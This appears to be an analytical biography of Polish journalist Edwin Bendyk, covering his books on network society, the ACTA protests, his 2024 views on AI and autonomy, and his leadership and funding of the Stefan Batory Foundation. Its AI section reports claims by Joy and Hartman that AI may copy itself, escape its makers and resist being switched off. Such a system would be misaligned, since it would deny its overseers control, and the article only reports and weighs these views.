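# Edwin Bendyk, Polish writer on technology and president of the Stefan Batory Foundation

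## Career as a journalist, author and teacher

Edwin Bendyk (born 1965) is a Polish journalist and author who writes about how technology affects society, politics and culture. He has worked for the weekly magazine *Polityka* since 1999 and has published six books, one of them with two co-authors. Since June 2020 he has also been president of the Stefan Batory Foundation, an independent organisation in Warsaw that funds civic groups and does its own policy work. George Soros and leaders of Poland's democratic opposition founded it in 1988.

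Bendyk, a science journalist, was not an obvious choice to lead a pro-democracy foundation. When the Batory Foundation (2020) announced that its Council had elected him, it listed his posts and books but did not explain the choice. His writing partly explains it. For years he had treated technology as a question about power: who controls information, and what a government can still command once citizens can organise without it. He also wrote about party politics. Green European Journal's *Edwin Bendyk*, the magazine's page on him, lists his January 2016 article "Poland After Kaczyński". The nationalist Law and Justice party (PiS) had then governed for only a few months, and Bendyk urged readers to start thinking about what would follow it, even if that looked like science fiction.

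He has drawn the connection himself. When Boniecka (2021) asked him in *Defending democracy* about his personal dream as head of the Foundation, he began with the worries he described in his latest book. This was his own view after nearly seven months in the post, not evidence of what the Council had in mind.

### Polityka

Bendyk's published biographies do not mention his education or any work before 1999, when he joined *Polityka*. The magazine began in 1957, after Stalinism had subsided in Poland, and under communism its criticism was moderate and stayed within the limits the state allowed. In 1990 its staff left the state-owned publisher, took the title with them and set up a cooperative, which later published two of Bendyk's books. *Polityka* is a centre-left, socially liberal magazine aimed at the intelligentsia. Its circulation fell from 245,000 in 2001 to 95,300 in 2021.

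Bendyk ran the Science and Civilisation section. The Foundation lists his interests as civilisation, modernisation, the environment, social and urban movements, and the effects of science and technology (mainly digital technology) on society, politics, culture and the economy. No biography separates what he commissioned as an editor from what he wrote as a columnist.

Sources disagree about how long he held the post. Biennale Warszawa's *Edwin Bendyk* lists him as head of the science section until 2020. NCK's *Edwin Bendyk*, a page that Poland's National Centre for Culture put up for an event in June 2025, still gives him the title. The earlier date is much more likely. In July 2020 the Foundation already described his role as head of the section in the past tense and his column in the present, and two later biographies, Impact CEE's *Meet our speaker* from 2024 and one from the Book Arsenal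 festival in 2026, describe him only as a writer for the magazine. The 2025 page probably repeats an old text. None of these sources gives the year he took over the section.

### The first three books

Bendyk published *Zatruta studnia* ("The Poisoned Well"), subtitled as a piece on power and freedom, in 2002. According to Monoskop's *Edwin Bendyk*, an entry in an online wiki on art and media, it won several prizes and was nominated for the 2003 Nike, Poland's most important literary award. In 2004 he published *Antymatrix*, subtitled "Man in a Labyrinth of Networks", and he later reused the name for his blog. *Miłość, wojna, rewolucja* ("Love, War, Revolution"), a volume of sketches for a time of crisis, followed in 2009. Biographers give each of these three books only a line and don't describe their arguments.

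BazHum's index *Edwin Bendyk* also lists an eight-page essay from 2003, "The False Consciousness of the Cyber-Revolutionary", in the journal *Zeszyty Artystyczne*. The University of Warsaw's library record *Dane szczegółowe autora* links Bendyk to the Polish editions of two foreign books but doesn't state his role in them. They are John Emsley's popular chemistry book *Molecules at an Exhibition* and *Free Culture* by the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who argued that copyright had come to restrict too much of what people do with culture. Bendyk returned to that subject in 2012.

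Bendyk's thinking in these years is easiest to follow in a shorter piece, "The Internet: Rubbish Heap or Treasure House of Culture?" It grew out of seminars that the sociologist Kazimierz Krzysztofek organised at the Centre for Contemporary Art in Warsaw. In 2010 examiners used the text in the Polish-language paper of the national school-leaving exam, and Bendyk wrote on his blog that he would not change a comma of what he had forecast.

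Bendyk returned to the argument that year in a long interview, Mateja (2010), in *Społeczeństwo sieciowe* ("Network Society"). Responding to the complaint that the internet overwhelms people with information, he said that people have always had more information than they could handle, and have always struggled to interpret it and act on it, alone or together. In his view, they coped by inventing media, each of which increased the amount of information a society could process, and the internet meets the same very old need.

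### The network society in 2010

In the same interview, Bendyk gave the fullest statement of the idea behind his next book. He distinguished between two terms then used for roughly the same reality. "Information society" refers to information as the material people now use to organise themselves, create value and form social ties. "Network society" refers to structure, meaning the relations between individuals and the way the whole is put together. He was wary of both terms because he thought concepts are useful only until they begin to stand in for reality, and he gave the history of the first as a warning. It began in Japan in the late 1960s as the name of a political plan to push information technology so hard that the economy would leap forward and society would modernise behind it. Personal computers did not yet exist, and what people now call the information society took shape only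 in the 1990s, with personal computers, networks and, least expected of all, mobile phones.

Bendyk's main example of a network society at work was Linux, the free operating system. Until the 1990s, he said, people commonly believed that only a corporation, with its hierarchy and order, could produce something as complicated as an operating system. In 1991 the Finnish programmer Linus Torvalds wrote a fragment of one, put it on the internet, and asked other programmers to check whether the idea made sense and possibly continue the work. By Bendyk's account, the system was fully working four years later, and by 2010 it ran many of the internet's servers and routers. Richard Stallman had worked out the moral, political and legal case for free software in the 1980s but lacked the infrastructure. Bendyk concluded that networked computers let people discard some of the inconvenient and limiting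 parts of older social structures.

When Mateja asked whether the network society surpassed the "real" one, Bendyk declined to rank them. He used "modernity" to mean the stage at which each problem had one best solution. In a network society, by contrast, people can make software, an encyclopaedia or a drug through a corporation, a fully open project, or a hybrid such as Mozilla, where thousands of people contributed to a web browser around a core of 250 employees. He added that it remains a capitalist society with class conflicts, and that little had changed in this respect since Marx.

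Borrowing from the sociologist Manuel Castells, Bendyk argued that earlier quarrels between young and old took place within a shared experience. The young played Elvis Presley and the old preferred the Polish crooner Mieczysław Fogg, but everybody used a gramophone and felt time pass in the same way. In his view, the internet and the mobile phone had ended this. Young people did several things within one hour, so an hour meant something different to them. They found each other by calling and texting, while their parents had relied on being at the factory at nine and at home by five. The gap was worst in Polish schools, which he described as almost the last institution of the modern era, run by the bell and organised like a barracks.

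The idea that the internet is one more answer to an old need fits a little awkwardly with the radical break described in the essay in the exam. Bendyk seems to think that the need stays the same while each new medium changes the people who use it. He cited research that media use affects the connections between brain cells, but said it was extremely difficult to establish whether this had produced a "new man". He also expected the gap between old and young to close by itself, because some older people would learn the new media and today's young would fight with their own children on common ground.

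Most of this rests on cases that Bendyk chose, which he knew was a weakness. Mateja put to him the sociologist Mirosława Marody's complaint that scholars of new media had produced either private professions of faith in progress or laments for a vanishing world. He defended the essay as the right form for a subject still emerging, and accepted any literary device that revealed the subject rather than obscuring it. That is a fair defence of a first look at a subject, but readers need empirical studies to find out whether the essayist is wrong, and Bendyk himself found these missing in Poland. He said he had discovered "with pain" that academics mostly thought the internet virtual and therefore not serious. Older professors of media could have written syntheses, but there was not yet any research for them to synthesise.

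Internet users protested when the Polish government put a register of banned websites into a draft gambling law. At a conference at Collegium Civitas, a university in Warsaw, on 1 March 2010, the minister Michał Boni called the protest a valuable lesson. Bendyk found this almost touching. In his view, officials had measured the potential of the information society in kilometres of fibre-optic cable, and were now learning that it existed whether they wanted it or not and could act politically without their permission. Observers had usually linked the internet's power to emancipate with the left, but Bendyk noticed that the Polish right was using it better, and he was surprised by how inept the left was.

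### Bunt sieci and the protests against ACTA

In January 2012 Poland was about to sign the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), an international treaty against counterfeit goods that also set standards for enforcing intellectual property rights. Bendyk responded to the protests that followed in *Bunt sieci* ("The Web Rebellion"), published that year and the best documented of his books. Magdalena Parus (2013), in *Book reviews*, describes it as 208 pages in two parts, with six sketches on the protests followed by a selection of his earlier articles on Polish society.

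On the evening of 21 January, hackers, including the group Anonymous, took down the websites of parliament, the prime minister's office and the ministry of culture, and those of the president and the anti-corruption bureau followed. On 24 January thousands of young people went into the streets in several Polish cities. They had no recognisable leader and paid little attention to the politicians who turned up. On 17 February the government withdrew its support for the treaty.

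Bendyk called this the first great mobilisation of the Third Republic, the Polish state since 1989, and the first post-modern revolution. He attributed it to a clash between two ways of handling information. In the old order, access to information is rationed and gives power to those who have it. In the digital one, people expect access and share what they learn, so search engines and trading sites cut profit margins and WikiLeaks publishes state secrets. Any attempt to restrict access then provokes fear and protest. The two sides were therefore fighting over privacy, ownership, democracy and common goods as well as the money from music, films and games. Bendyk wrote that the authorities did not see it coming because their polls did not show that for most Poles "information highways have taken priority over actual highways".

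For the protesters' own view, Bendyk turned to Piotr Czerski, born in 1981, whose manifesto *We, the Web Kids* describes the internet as a layer of reality rather than a separate place. The generational break from the 2010 interview now had political consequences. The young had treated ACTA as a project to complete efficiently. They focused more on their own goal than on an enemy and expressed their interests in the language of universal rights.

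Bendyk asked what the protesters' politics were but gave no simple answer. He suggested that they might be heirs of Marx who wanted to abolish ownership online, or children of Leszek Balcerowicz, the economist behind Poland's market reforms, who wanted the state to leave them alone. They might also be a new kind of nationalist, under the slogan "Internet, Honour, Motherland". The protesters had different social backgrounds and political convictions, and they could oppose the treaty together without resolving those differences.

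Parus reports the argument with approval and hardly tests it. She offers slight praise, saying that the subject is interesting, the articles offer insight into Polish society, and Bendyk does not shy away from history. She names no faults, but there is at least one. By her own summary, the movement was peaceful, restrained and aimed at a single task, and it succeeded in under four weeks. Attempts to start a Polish branch of the wider Outraged (*Indignados*) protests had failed a few months before. The movement looks more like a very effective veto than a revolution, and its success leaves open whether people who can stop a treaty this way can also build or govern anything. The book is stronger on why the state was taken by surprise, and this account fits what Bendyk had already said about the gambling law in 2010.

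### From 2014 to the present

Bendyk wrote *Jak żyć w świecie, który oszalał* ("How to Live in a World Gone Mad", 2014) with the psychologist Jacek Santorski and the economist Witold Orłowski. Accounts of his work rarely mention the book. Biennale Warszawa lists it, but the Foundation left it off its list of his books.

Bendyk's latest book, the 360-page *W Polsce, czyli wszędzie* ("In Poland, That Is, Everywhere"), came out in 2020. Its subtitle describes it as a piece on the fall and the future of the world. Bendyk told Boniecka that the book reflects a deep worry about changes taking place in many countries and in all fields of life. He said that nobody should take democracy for granted, that Poland was one of several nations where democracy, justice and equality were in decline, and that people had to study the social, economic, political and cultural changes and ask what future their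 civilisation has. In *Addressing the Complexity*, Sawczuk (2020) discussed the book in light of the pandemic and, following the French philosopher Bruno Latour, observed that the coronavirus had given tangible meaning to abstract claims about a global civilisation.

In a 2010 interview, Bendyk suggested that culture was flourishing thanks to new media. His tone was darker in a January 2021 interview, where he cited widespread fake news as one reason why democratic societies need the publications of foundations like his. Two interviews are too little evidence that he changed his mind. He had already spoken of class conflict and the right's skill online in the earlier one, and he had never promised that networks would favour democrats.

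He has continued to work as a journalist since becoming president. The Book Arsenal festival's 2026 biography lists him as a columnist for the weekly *Polityka* and the writer of the *Antymatrix* blog, which Biennale Warszawa gives the longer title "Antimatrix II. From the journal of a cognivoyager". He also runs a podcast, *Rozumieć Ukrainę* ("Understanding Ukraine"), and the festival's May 2026 programme listed him for a discussion of the growing wall between Poles and Ukrainians. In 2010 he wondered whether a magazine would still need staff journalists in ten or twenty years, or whether freelance "information brokers" would replace them.

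### Teaching and public roles

Bendyk taught well before he had a research centre. According to his Monoskop entry, which ends with his second book, he taught courses on social networks, knowledge management and digital culture at the Warsaw School of Social Psychology and the Polish Academy of Sciences, and lectured on modern ideas at Collegium Civitas. He also helped to organise Kultura 2.0, an event in Warsaw in 2006.

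In 2010 he founded the Centre for Future Studies at Collegium Civitas, where, according to the Foundation, he teaches "contemporary challenges". Personal Democracy Forum's undated profile, *Edwin Bendyk*, lists him as the Centre's director, and he still headed it in January 2021. Most biographies call him its founder, but the Book Arsenal text says he "co-founded" it. None of them names a co-founder or lists anything the Centre has produced, so its importance as a research body is hard to judge.

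The biographies also differ on his rank at the Polish Academy of Sciences. In a 2020 announcement, the Batory Foundation described him as a professor at the Academy's Graduate School for Social Research and at Lancaster University. The National Centre for Culture and Impact CEE both call him a lecturer at the Graduate School, and neither mentions Lancaster. "Lecturer" is the safer description, since the Foundation's announcement put "Prof." or "Dr." before the names of the academics it had elected alongside him, but not before his.

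Bendyk had rather traditional views on what journalism students should learn. He told Mateja that the internet had not changed the canon of a humanistic education, and that online reporters needed to read critically and analyze sources like any others. He also warned against living entirely online. Reporters, he said, should keep up direct contact with people and do most of their observing in the physical world. He was cautiously hopeful about younger lecturers and doctoral students, who were studying their own reality, sometimes against the wishes of the academic hierarchy.

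Bendyk belongs to the Polish PEN Club, a writers' association, and the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The Foundation says he is on the think tank's board, while other biographers describe him only as a member. He formerly chaired the board of the National Audiovisual Institute, and the Foundation also lists a seat on the board of the National Centre for Culture.

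## What he says about artificial intelligence

Bendyk's fullest known statement on artificial intelligence is an interview with Jacek Bańka of Radio Kraków, the city's public broadcaster. The station's text is undated, but Bendyk mentions "this year's" Nobel laureates in economics, including Daron Acemoglu, so the interview took place between mid-October and the end of 2024. It was part of a theme week on what AI gives people and what it takes away, for which Bendyk also wrote an essay, "Artificial Intelligence: More Freedom, Less Personal Autonomy". *Sztuczna inteligencja. Co nam daje co nam zabiera*, the station's overview of the series, quotes the essay's opening. The essay is very likely the text Bańka asked him about.

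The week accompanied an experiment in which Radio Kraków relaunched one of its digital channels, OFF Radio Kraków, with programmes made almost entirely by AI. Radio Kraków's editor-in-chief told listeners that he did not intend to replace anyone with AI, and blamed journalists for spreading the story that he did. When Bańka asked Bendyk whether everyone would become superfluous, the question was therefore also relevant to the station itself, though neither man mentioned the channel.

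Bendyk may have gone further in his *Polityka* column or on his blog. The interview records his view in late 2024, when the public mostly knew AI as a chatbot.

### A revolution two centuries old

Bańka began by citing Bendyk, who had written that the "march of intellect" might be ending because people are no longer needed. The phrase was a British slogan of the 1820s that mostly meant knowledge was reaching people who had never had it, through cheap books and lectures for workers. Caricaturists responded with prints of steam-powered horses and flying machines.

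Bendyk says people saw at the start of the industrial revolution, long before computers, that mechanisation encloses human knowledge in a system. At first the system helps the person who works with it, but at a certain point it stops helping and begins to dominate. Computers later made it possible to do the same directly in intellectual work, and ChatGPT is a recent result.

This history makes him wary of the word "revolution". His essay opens by noting that many observers compare AI to the wheel or the use of fire. He calls it a strange revolution, since it has already gone on for several decades and people have described almost every change in information processing as revolutionary. In the interview he stretched the period to two hundred years, and said that new inventions did change reality in that time but we are still human. He said he had no clear answer on whether the present change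 is radically different, and that he was only trying to show what was at stake.

Most of what Bendyk says later in the interview depends on the revolution having begun with the factory rather than with computers. If it did, what happened to factory workers is evidence about what will happen to people who work alongside AI, whereas a revolution that began with computers would make AI the latest stage of one technology.

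Bańka then asked whether the social effects would resemble those of earlier revolutions, and Bendyk cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose book *Nexus* had not yet appeared in Polish. According to Bendyk, Harari sees a fundamental difference in that AI systems can shape themselves. One system already teaches another, developing its ability to function and even make decisions on its own. Bendyk gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go from the rules alone. Within weeks it was producing strategies that the best human players had not imagined.

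AlphaGo Zero is a fairly weak example of a system that shapes itself. Its engineers gave it the rules and the learning method, Go has an unambiguous winner, and the program could not change its goal of winning. Bendyk's remark about systems teaching one another is much more convincing, and has become more so since he made it. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research.

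Bendyk never said whether Harari had persuaded him, and the history he recounts is not an answer to Harari's point. Two centuries of exaggerated announcements are a good reason to distrust the next one, but they are little evidence about a machine that helps to build its successor, which no power loom did. By contrast, Jan Hartman, a philosopher and bioethicist who took part in the same series, called his essay "Artificial Intelligence Is More Than a Revolution". He told Radio Kraków that the change was certainly bigger than the arrival of the internet, although he did not claim to know how big or how fast.

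### More freedom, less autonomy

The title of Bendyk's essay contains his most distinctive idea, that technology has made people both freer and less autonomous. He uses "freedom" to mean the range of lives open to a person. When 80% of people had to work in farming, he told Bańka, 80% of fates were already settled, because those people could not leave the land. In highly developed countries 2–3% now work in farming, and everyone else has far more choice, for instance of occupation. He uses "autonomy" more narrowly, to mean a person's ability to make a particular decision without a machine shaping it. He argued that the machine that gave people their freedom takes a growing part in those decisions, and that people do not realise how entangled they are.

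His numbers are rough. The modern figure is about right for the richest countries, though Poland's share is well above it. The older figure fits a peasant society such as eighteenth-century Poland better than it fits England, where fewer than half of workers farmed by 1800. His argument depends only on the direction of the change, which nobody disputes.

Bendyk gave no example of an entangled decision, but one might be a young woman from a farming village choosing a career. She can now become a nurse, an accountant or a programmer. She may find her course through a search engine that ranks the results, apply to an employer whose software sorts the applications, and ask a chatbot whether to take the job. Her great-grandmother had almost none of these options, and machines played no part in the few decisions she made.

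Bendyk links the growth of freedom to the loss of autonomy through the march of intellect. In his account, if every machine is stored human knowledge, a tractor and a chatbot are early and late stages of the same thing. A reader who doubts this can accept that freedom has grown and autonomy has shrunk, and still deny that gaining the first required losing the second. Tractors, fertiliser and factory jobs moved people off the land, and Western countries had made most of that move before personal computers existed. In principle, then, people could keep the freedom and refuse machine advice on matters such as careers.

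The comparison also lacks a baseline for autonomy. Machines didn't influence a peasant's decisions, but landlords, priests, fathers and village custom strongly did. If autonomy means independence from any outside influence, it is not clear that it has fallen. Bendyk's better point is that people don't notice the new influence, whereas a peasant knew who the landlord was. This also makes the claim hard to test, since people can't report in a survey what they haven't noticed. Researchers would have to compare the decisions people make with and without a machine's help, and Bendyk cited no such work.

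The novelist Jacek Dukaj had made a more extreme version of the argument two years earlier in *Sztuczna inteligencja* (Dukaj 2022), an essay for the Polish Civic Congress. He assumes that AI is not malicious, that no tyrant or conspirator directs it, and that its decisions benefit people because they are more rational, effective and profitable than the ones people make themselves. But he argues that if people let AI optimise everything for the sake of human welfare, they will inevitably cease to be agents. He then asks whether anyone will mind in two or three generations.

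Dukaj, unlike Bendyk, explains why people give up their decisions. The machine decides better, so each surrender is reasonable and there is no obvious point at which to stop. Bendyk describes a trade-off and does not say that autonomy must keep shrinking. Dukaj's "inevitably" applies only if people choose to optimise everything. Both men leave open whether people used to the machine's help could still choose otherwise.

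### Ford's wages and the direction of technology

Bendyk rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to it. For support he cited *Power and Progress* by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with James Robinson. Bendyk described the book as an analysis of about a thousand years of technical progress in the Euro-Atlantic world. In his summary, engineers supply inventions, but institutions set the terms on which society uses them.

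Bendyk gave the example of Henry Ford. A corporation can use machines to get rid of workers, but Ford brought in the assembly line and sharply raised wages, because he decided it was better to pay his workers well and turn them into customers. Bendyk said this solution was not obvious then and is not obvious today. He had made a similar point in 2010, when he noted that people could make the same kind of software through a corporation, an open project or a mixture of the two.

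The Ford story works as an argument against strict determinism, which holds that a given machine leads to a given social order. A single case of two employers using the same machine differently is enough to refute that. But Bendyk also wants to conclude that people can steer AI towards cooperation with workers, and the Ford story is much less useful for that.

Ford introduced the five-dollar day in January 1914 because he needed his workers to stay. Men were leaving the assembly line so fast that he had to hire several times his workforce in a year to keep it running, and higher pay kept them there. The idea that he was creating customers is a weak explanation, because his employees could never have bought more than a small fraction of the cars they built. The line made each worker more productive but still needed workers, so they could put pressure on Ford by leaving. An employer whose software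 can do the whole job doesn't have this reason to raise pay.

Ford was also one businessman acting in his own interest. His case is little help in understanding the institutions, such as unions, courts and parliaments, that could make other employers do the same when it is unprofitable. *Power and Progress* gives these institutions a large role and is gloomier than Bendyk's summary suggests. It describes how output rose for decades in early industrial Britain while most workers gained little, until they acquired enough power to claim a share. If that is the precedent, institutions did eventually steer how factories were used, but too late to help the first generations of factory workers.

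How much time institutions have to shape AI depends on the size and speed of its effects. Jakub Growiec, who teaches at the Warsaw School of Economics and advises Poland's central bank, warns in *Świat ery AGI* (2025) that AI could take over many human tasks and radically change the foundations of the global order. He allows for a happy outcome, "fully automated luxury communism", but thinks dark ones are more likely: a humanity split into castes, extreme inequality, or digital dictatorships run by a general AI. The claim that institutions shape technology could still hold under changes on that scale, but if the changes came quickly, institutions would have far less time than they had with the factory.

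Bendyk told Bańka that people still have influence over the direction of AI, but a few minutes earlier he had said that machines take a growing part in human decisions without people realising it. These claims are in tension, because decisions about how to use AI are human decisions too. A minister who asks a chatbot to summarise the options for regulating chatbots is subject to the influence Bendyk describes. He could reply that a parliament or a union, where people argue openly, resists this influence better than someone alone with a screen. That seems plausible, but he did not make the argument, and without it his warning about autonomy weakens his claim that people can still direct the technology.

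### Whether people become superfluous

When Bańka asked whether we will all be superfluous, Bendyk answered that this may happen but need not. He said people can use AI to replace workers, or they can create conditions in which a person works with the machine and gets more done. If they find the rules for such cooperation, he said, the question of redundancy will lose its meaning, because cooperation will be the obvious strategy.

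Bendyk's conclusion depends on the "if". Cooperation is the obvious strategy only as long as the person adds something the machine lacks, at a price somebody will pay. In that case Bendyk is right and the worry goes away. But if the machine does as well alone, an employer has no commercial reason to keep the person, and "rules of cooperation" would have to mean laws, taxes or collective agreements that make employing people worthwhile. Bendyk did not say which rules he had in mind. He also spoke only of efficiency at work, which leaves out people who would like to be needed for some other reason.

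Hartman told Radio Kraków that very many people would become completely unnecessary and that all creative professions would suffer. He had already stopped setting written work for his students because a machine would do it better. He said he felt degraded knowing that within a few years a program trained on his texts would write in his style, and probably improve on it. Hartman generalised from his own trade, as Bendyk did from Ford's, and neither offered data on employment.

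At the start, Bańka noted that Bendyk had quoted Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, in his writing. Joy (2000) warned in the *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. According to *Tehnološke zabilješke* (2016), a column that Dušan Ražem edits in a Croatian chemistry journal, an "industry of dystopia" grew out of the essay. Later contributors, among them Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, shifted its focus to AI.

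Joy's title fits a conversation about jobs, but his subject was human survival. He was afraid of technologies that could copy themselves and escape their makers, and he wanted researchers to give up some lines of work altogether. A society could employ every worker alongside a machine and still face this danger, and Ford's wages have no bearing on it. Bendyk's "may, but need not" answers Bańka's question about superfluous people but doesn't address Joy's question about survival.

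### Old letters and failed experiments

Bendyk was most enthusiastic about what AI can do with the past. Bańka had suggested that the past might need us even if the future does not, and Bendyk applied this idea to two kinds of material.

One was the written record of culture. Scholars in the digital humanities use computers to trace where ideas came from and how they spread through large collections of texts. Bendyk's example was the Enlightenment, whose thinkers built something like an internet out of letters. Researchers who digitise those letters can reconstruct how ideas circulated and ask which are relevant again. He credited Denis Diderot with about 20,000 letters, but the figure probably belongs to Voltaire, whose published correspondence contains roughly that many, including letters written to him. Diderot's is far smaller.

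The other was science, where Bendyk said the volume of knowledge has doubled every 12 to 15 years, depending on the discipline, since the seventeenth century. Newton could still grasp a part of what was known in his day, but nobody can do so now without technology. Machines can find connections that a human reader would miss, and existing knowledge may contain the seeds of many discoveries. Bendyk acknowledged that the doubling measures only quantity, and the need to sort good material from bad is another reason to want help.

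He claimed that such systems had already greatly accelerated work on COVID vaccines, which probably overstates their role. Scientists used AI, but the speed owed more to years of earlier research on coronaviruses and messenger RNA, and to governments that paid for trials and manufacturing at the same time.

Bendyk's most interesting suggestion was to learn from failed research. He cited *The Science of Science*, a book co-written by the network researcher Albert-László Barabási, for the point that scholars now have new tools for analysing research that did not work. Explaining why something failed may show how to solve the problem, so failures can be as instructive as successes. One practical obstacle, which Bendyk did not raise, is that scientists publish far fewer of their failures than of their successes, and a machine cannot search records that were never shared. His proposal would need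 laboratories to start recording and sharing what went wrong, which supports his general view that the value of a technology depends on what institutions do.

These hopes continue his argument from 2010 that people invent media to cope with too much information. AI that reads old letters and forgotten experiments is another such medium. This use also fits his concern for autonomy better than AI as an adviser does, because the scholar still has to interpret the results.

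### Control, law and civil liberties

Bendyk has made no known statement on whether people could lose control of AI systems, on alignment (the technical work of making such systems pursue the goals their makers intend), or on any particular AI law. He has spoken of machines that begin to dominate people and relayed Harari's point about systems that shape themselves, but he did not develop either into a view about control.

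His silence in the interview is partly due to Bańka's questions. Bańka first asked Hartman about a Polish bill on AI, published the week before, which would set up a supervisory commission and allow fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's annual income. He did not ask Bendyk a similar question. Hartman replied that the bill looked like a law on controlling the internet written in 1992. He thinks AI will be hard to control or switch off, and that it will copy itself and produce "wild" entities that act freely. He says people can at best hope that decent companies with well-secured products dominate the market, and that even this would only delay matters. Bendyk's silence does not show whether he agrees with Hartman.

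The National Centre for Culture listed him for a two-hour debate on 4 June 2025 in the library of the European Solidarity Centre in Gdańsk, under the title "Digital Democracy. Will the World of Artificial Intelligence Hold a Place for Civil Liberties?" The programme does not include his answer. His distinction between freedom and autonomy makes the question harder, because civil liberties mostly stop a government from forbidding people to speak, meet or choose, and offer much less protection against software that helps to make the choice.

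## Leading the Stefan Batory Foundation

Bendyk, who argues that institutions set the conditions under which a society uses its inventions, has led the Stefan Batory Foundation since 2020. The Foundation mainly gives grants to organisations that work for the public good. It also runs campaigns, publishes research, monitors public bodies and presses for changes in the law. Its annual report, *Sprawozdanie 2025* (Fundacja Batorego, 2026), lists its priorities as improving Polish democracy, strengthening the role of citizens in public life, and building cooperation within the European Union and with Central and Eastern Europe.

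### Election and terms

The Foundation's Council elects the Board, which directs the work. On 26 June 2020 the Council elected Bendyk president for a term that ran until 2022. He had sat on the previous Board, according to the Foundation's Polish announcement.

He succeeded Aleksander Smolar, who had led the Board since 1991. Smolar decided not to stand again after 29 years but stayed on as an adviser on strategy and international affairs. At the same meeting, the historian of ideas Marcin Król stepped down as chair of the Council, a post he had held since 2009, and the sociologist Andrzej Rychard replaced him.

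The dates of Bendyk's later terms are unclear. If the Council kept to two-year terms, it re-elected him in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The annual report lists him as president for 2025. He still led the Foundation on 1 October 2026, the date of an interview on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, *Якщо громадська думка в Польщі стане антиєвропейською підтримка євроінтеграції України втратить сенс* (2026). He very probably still held the post in December.

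People tend to move between the Board and the Council. Rychard had served on the Board from 2004 to 2010. Mikołaj Cześnik, a political scientist who had served on the Board with Bendyk, succeeded Rychard as chair of the Council in July 2025. The Council decides whether Bendyk stays, so having his former colleague as chair provides continuity but gives the Council less distance from the people it has to judge.

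Bendyk ran the office with Ewa Kulik-Bielińska, who was managing director when he arrived and headed the staff until March 2025. The Foundation then appointed an operations director, which may have left more decisions to the president and the Board.

### Who pays

The Foundation spent 24.5 million złoty (about €5.8 million) in 2025, 71% of it on programmes and 26% on administration. It made 56 grants, along with some very small ones for local groups.

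According to the Stefan Batory Foundation's accounts, it received 19.4 million złoty in grants and donations. About a third came from the Foundation to Promote Open Society in New York, part of George Soros's philanthropic network, and slightly less came from the European Commission. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein gave another 13% through their funds for poorer European countries. Polish taxpayers, who may assign 1.5% of their income tax to a charity, contributed 1.9 million złoty this way. Individuals gave 81,000 złoty directly, and one perfumery gave slightly less than half that amount.

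In January 2021 Bendyk called the Foundation a financially independent private institution. Its balance sheet mostly supports that description. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about 243 million złoty in investments, enough to cover almost ten years of spending at that year's rate, so it could lose any one donor, including Soros's network, and keep operating.

Donors still shape what the Foundation does. More than half of the 11.8 million złoty it spent on grant programmes in 2025 went through the Equal Rights Programme, which uses EU money to promote the rights in the EU's charter. The Foundation chose to apply for that money but must spend it on the agreed purpose.

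Its spending on core activities also halved, from 34.5 million złoty in 2024 to 17.4 million in 2025, most likely because it spent much of 2025 preparing new grant programmes.

### His account of the job

Bendyk described his role most fully in the interview with Boniecka for the *Warsaw Business Journal*, when PiS was still in power. He saw the job as continuing the Foundation's mission of supporting democracy and civil society. When she asked whether the situation looked bleak, he paused and then said no.

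Bendyk said that the Foundation had no connection to any party and confirmed that it had no active party members. Boniecka asked about the citizens' movement that Rafał Trzaskowski was organising to encourage people to vote for democracy. Trzaskowski, a liberal politician, had lost the 2020 presidential election as the candidate of Civic Platform, then the main opposition party. Bendyk replied that the Foundation would not formally join the movement or support it directly, but could cooperate with it as with any other organisation that shared its values.

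This line is workable, though less neutral than it sounds. Any party could in principle meet the test of shared values, but Bendyk counted the rule of law and free public institutions among those values, and he thought the governing party was damaging both.

The rule against party ties did little to keep the Foundation out of political conflict, as Bendyk's own example shows. Together with 1,200 other organisations, the Foundation had backed Zuzanna Rudzińska-Bluszcz, a candidate without a party, for commissioner for human rights. The PiS majority in parliament rejected her, and Bendyk said the Foundation supported her nevertheless.

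Bendyk's personal dream was for the Foundation to ask all citizens about the future of their civilisation and to make their voices heard beyond Poland, though he did not explain how.

### Grants, villages and books

By 2025 the Foundation was consulting citizens mostly about local matters. Its oldest campaign of this kind, *Masz Głos* ("You Have a Voice"), has run since 2006 and helps residents deal with their local authorities. In 2025, 180 groups from 169 places took part. They carried out about 800 consultations, meetings and other activities involving 9,700 people, and the Foundation gave out 54 grants of up to 600 złoty each. The projects that won its prizes for 2024 included a community garden in Kutno and an effort to reduce noise on a lake in northern Poland.

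Discussion of the future took place elsewhere, mainly among intellectuals. During Bendyk's presidency the Foundation set up a prize in memory of Marcin Król, who died in 2020. It awards 50,000 złoty a year for a book on ideas, society or research on the future, which is close to Bendyk's own field. He chaired five of the seven public debates connected with the prize in 2025. Three economists who had written about inequality in Poland won that year. To achieve Bendyk's dream, the Foundation would have to combine these two kinds of work and ask the gardeners of Kutno the same questions it asks prize-winning authors.

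The Foundation commissioned a study of how the government, local councils, rescue services and residents coped with the 2024 floods in south-western Poland. In December 2025 Bendyk chaired a public debate on the study's conclusions in Lądek-Zdrój, one of the flooded towns, with a local activist and officials responsible for the recovery.

In June 2025 the Foundation and four partners won an open competition to run a €83.5 million civil society fund in Poland until 2031, the largest undertaking of Bendyk's presidency. The partners are three Polish foundations and an association of Norwegian voluntary organisations. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein provide the money, which is for groups working on matters such as democracy, human rights, disinformation and the climate. Spread evenly over seven years, the fund would pay out roughly 50 million złoty a year, twice the Foundation's total spending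 in 2025.

A fund of that size gives its managers considerable influence over which Polish organisations grow. Fundacja Batorego promises openness and equal access in awarding grants, but one programme, its own grants in support of democracy, is open only to organisations that the Board invites by name. The programme is small, at most 2.3 million złoty in 2025. Inviting applicants is quick and may suit urgent work, but groups the Board doesn't know can't apply. Open competitions will matter much more in the new fund, where most of the money comes from foreign taxpayers.

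### The 2025 presidential election

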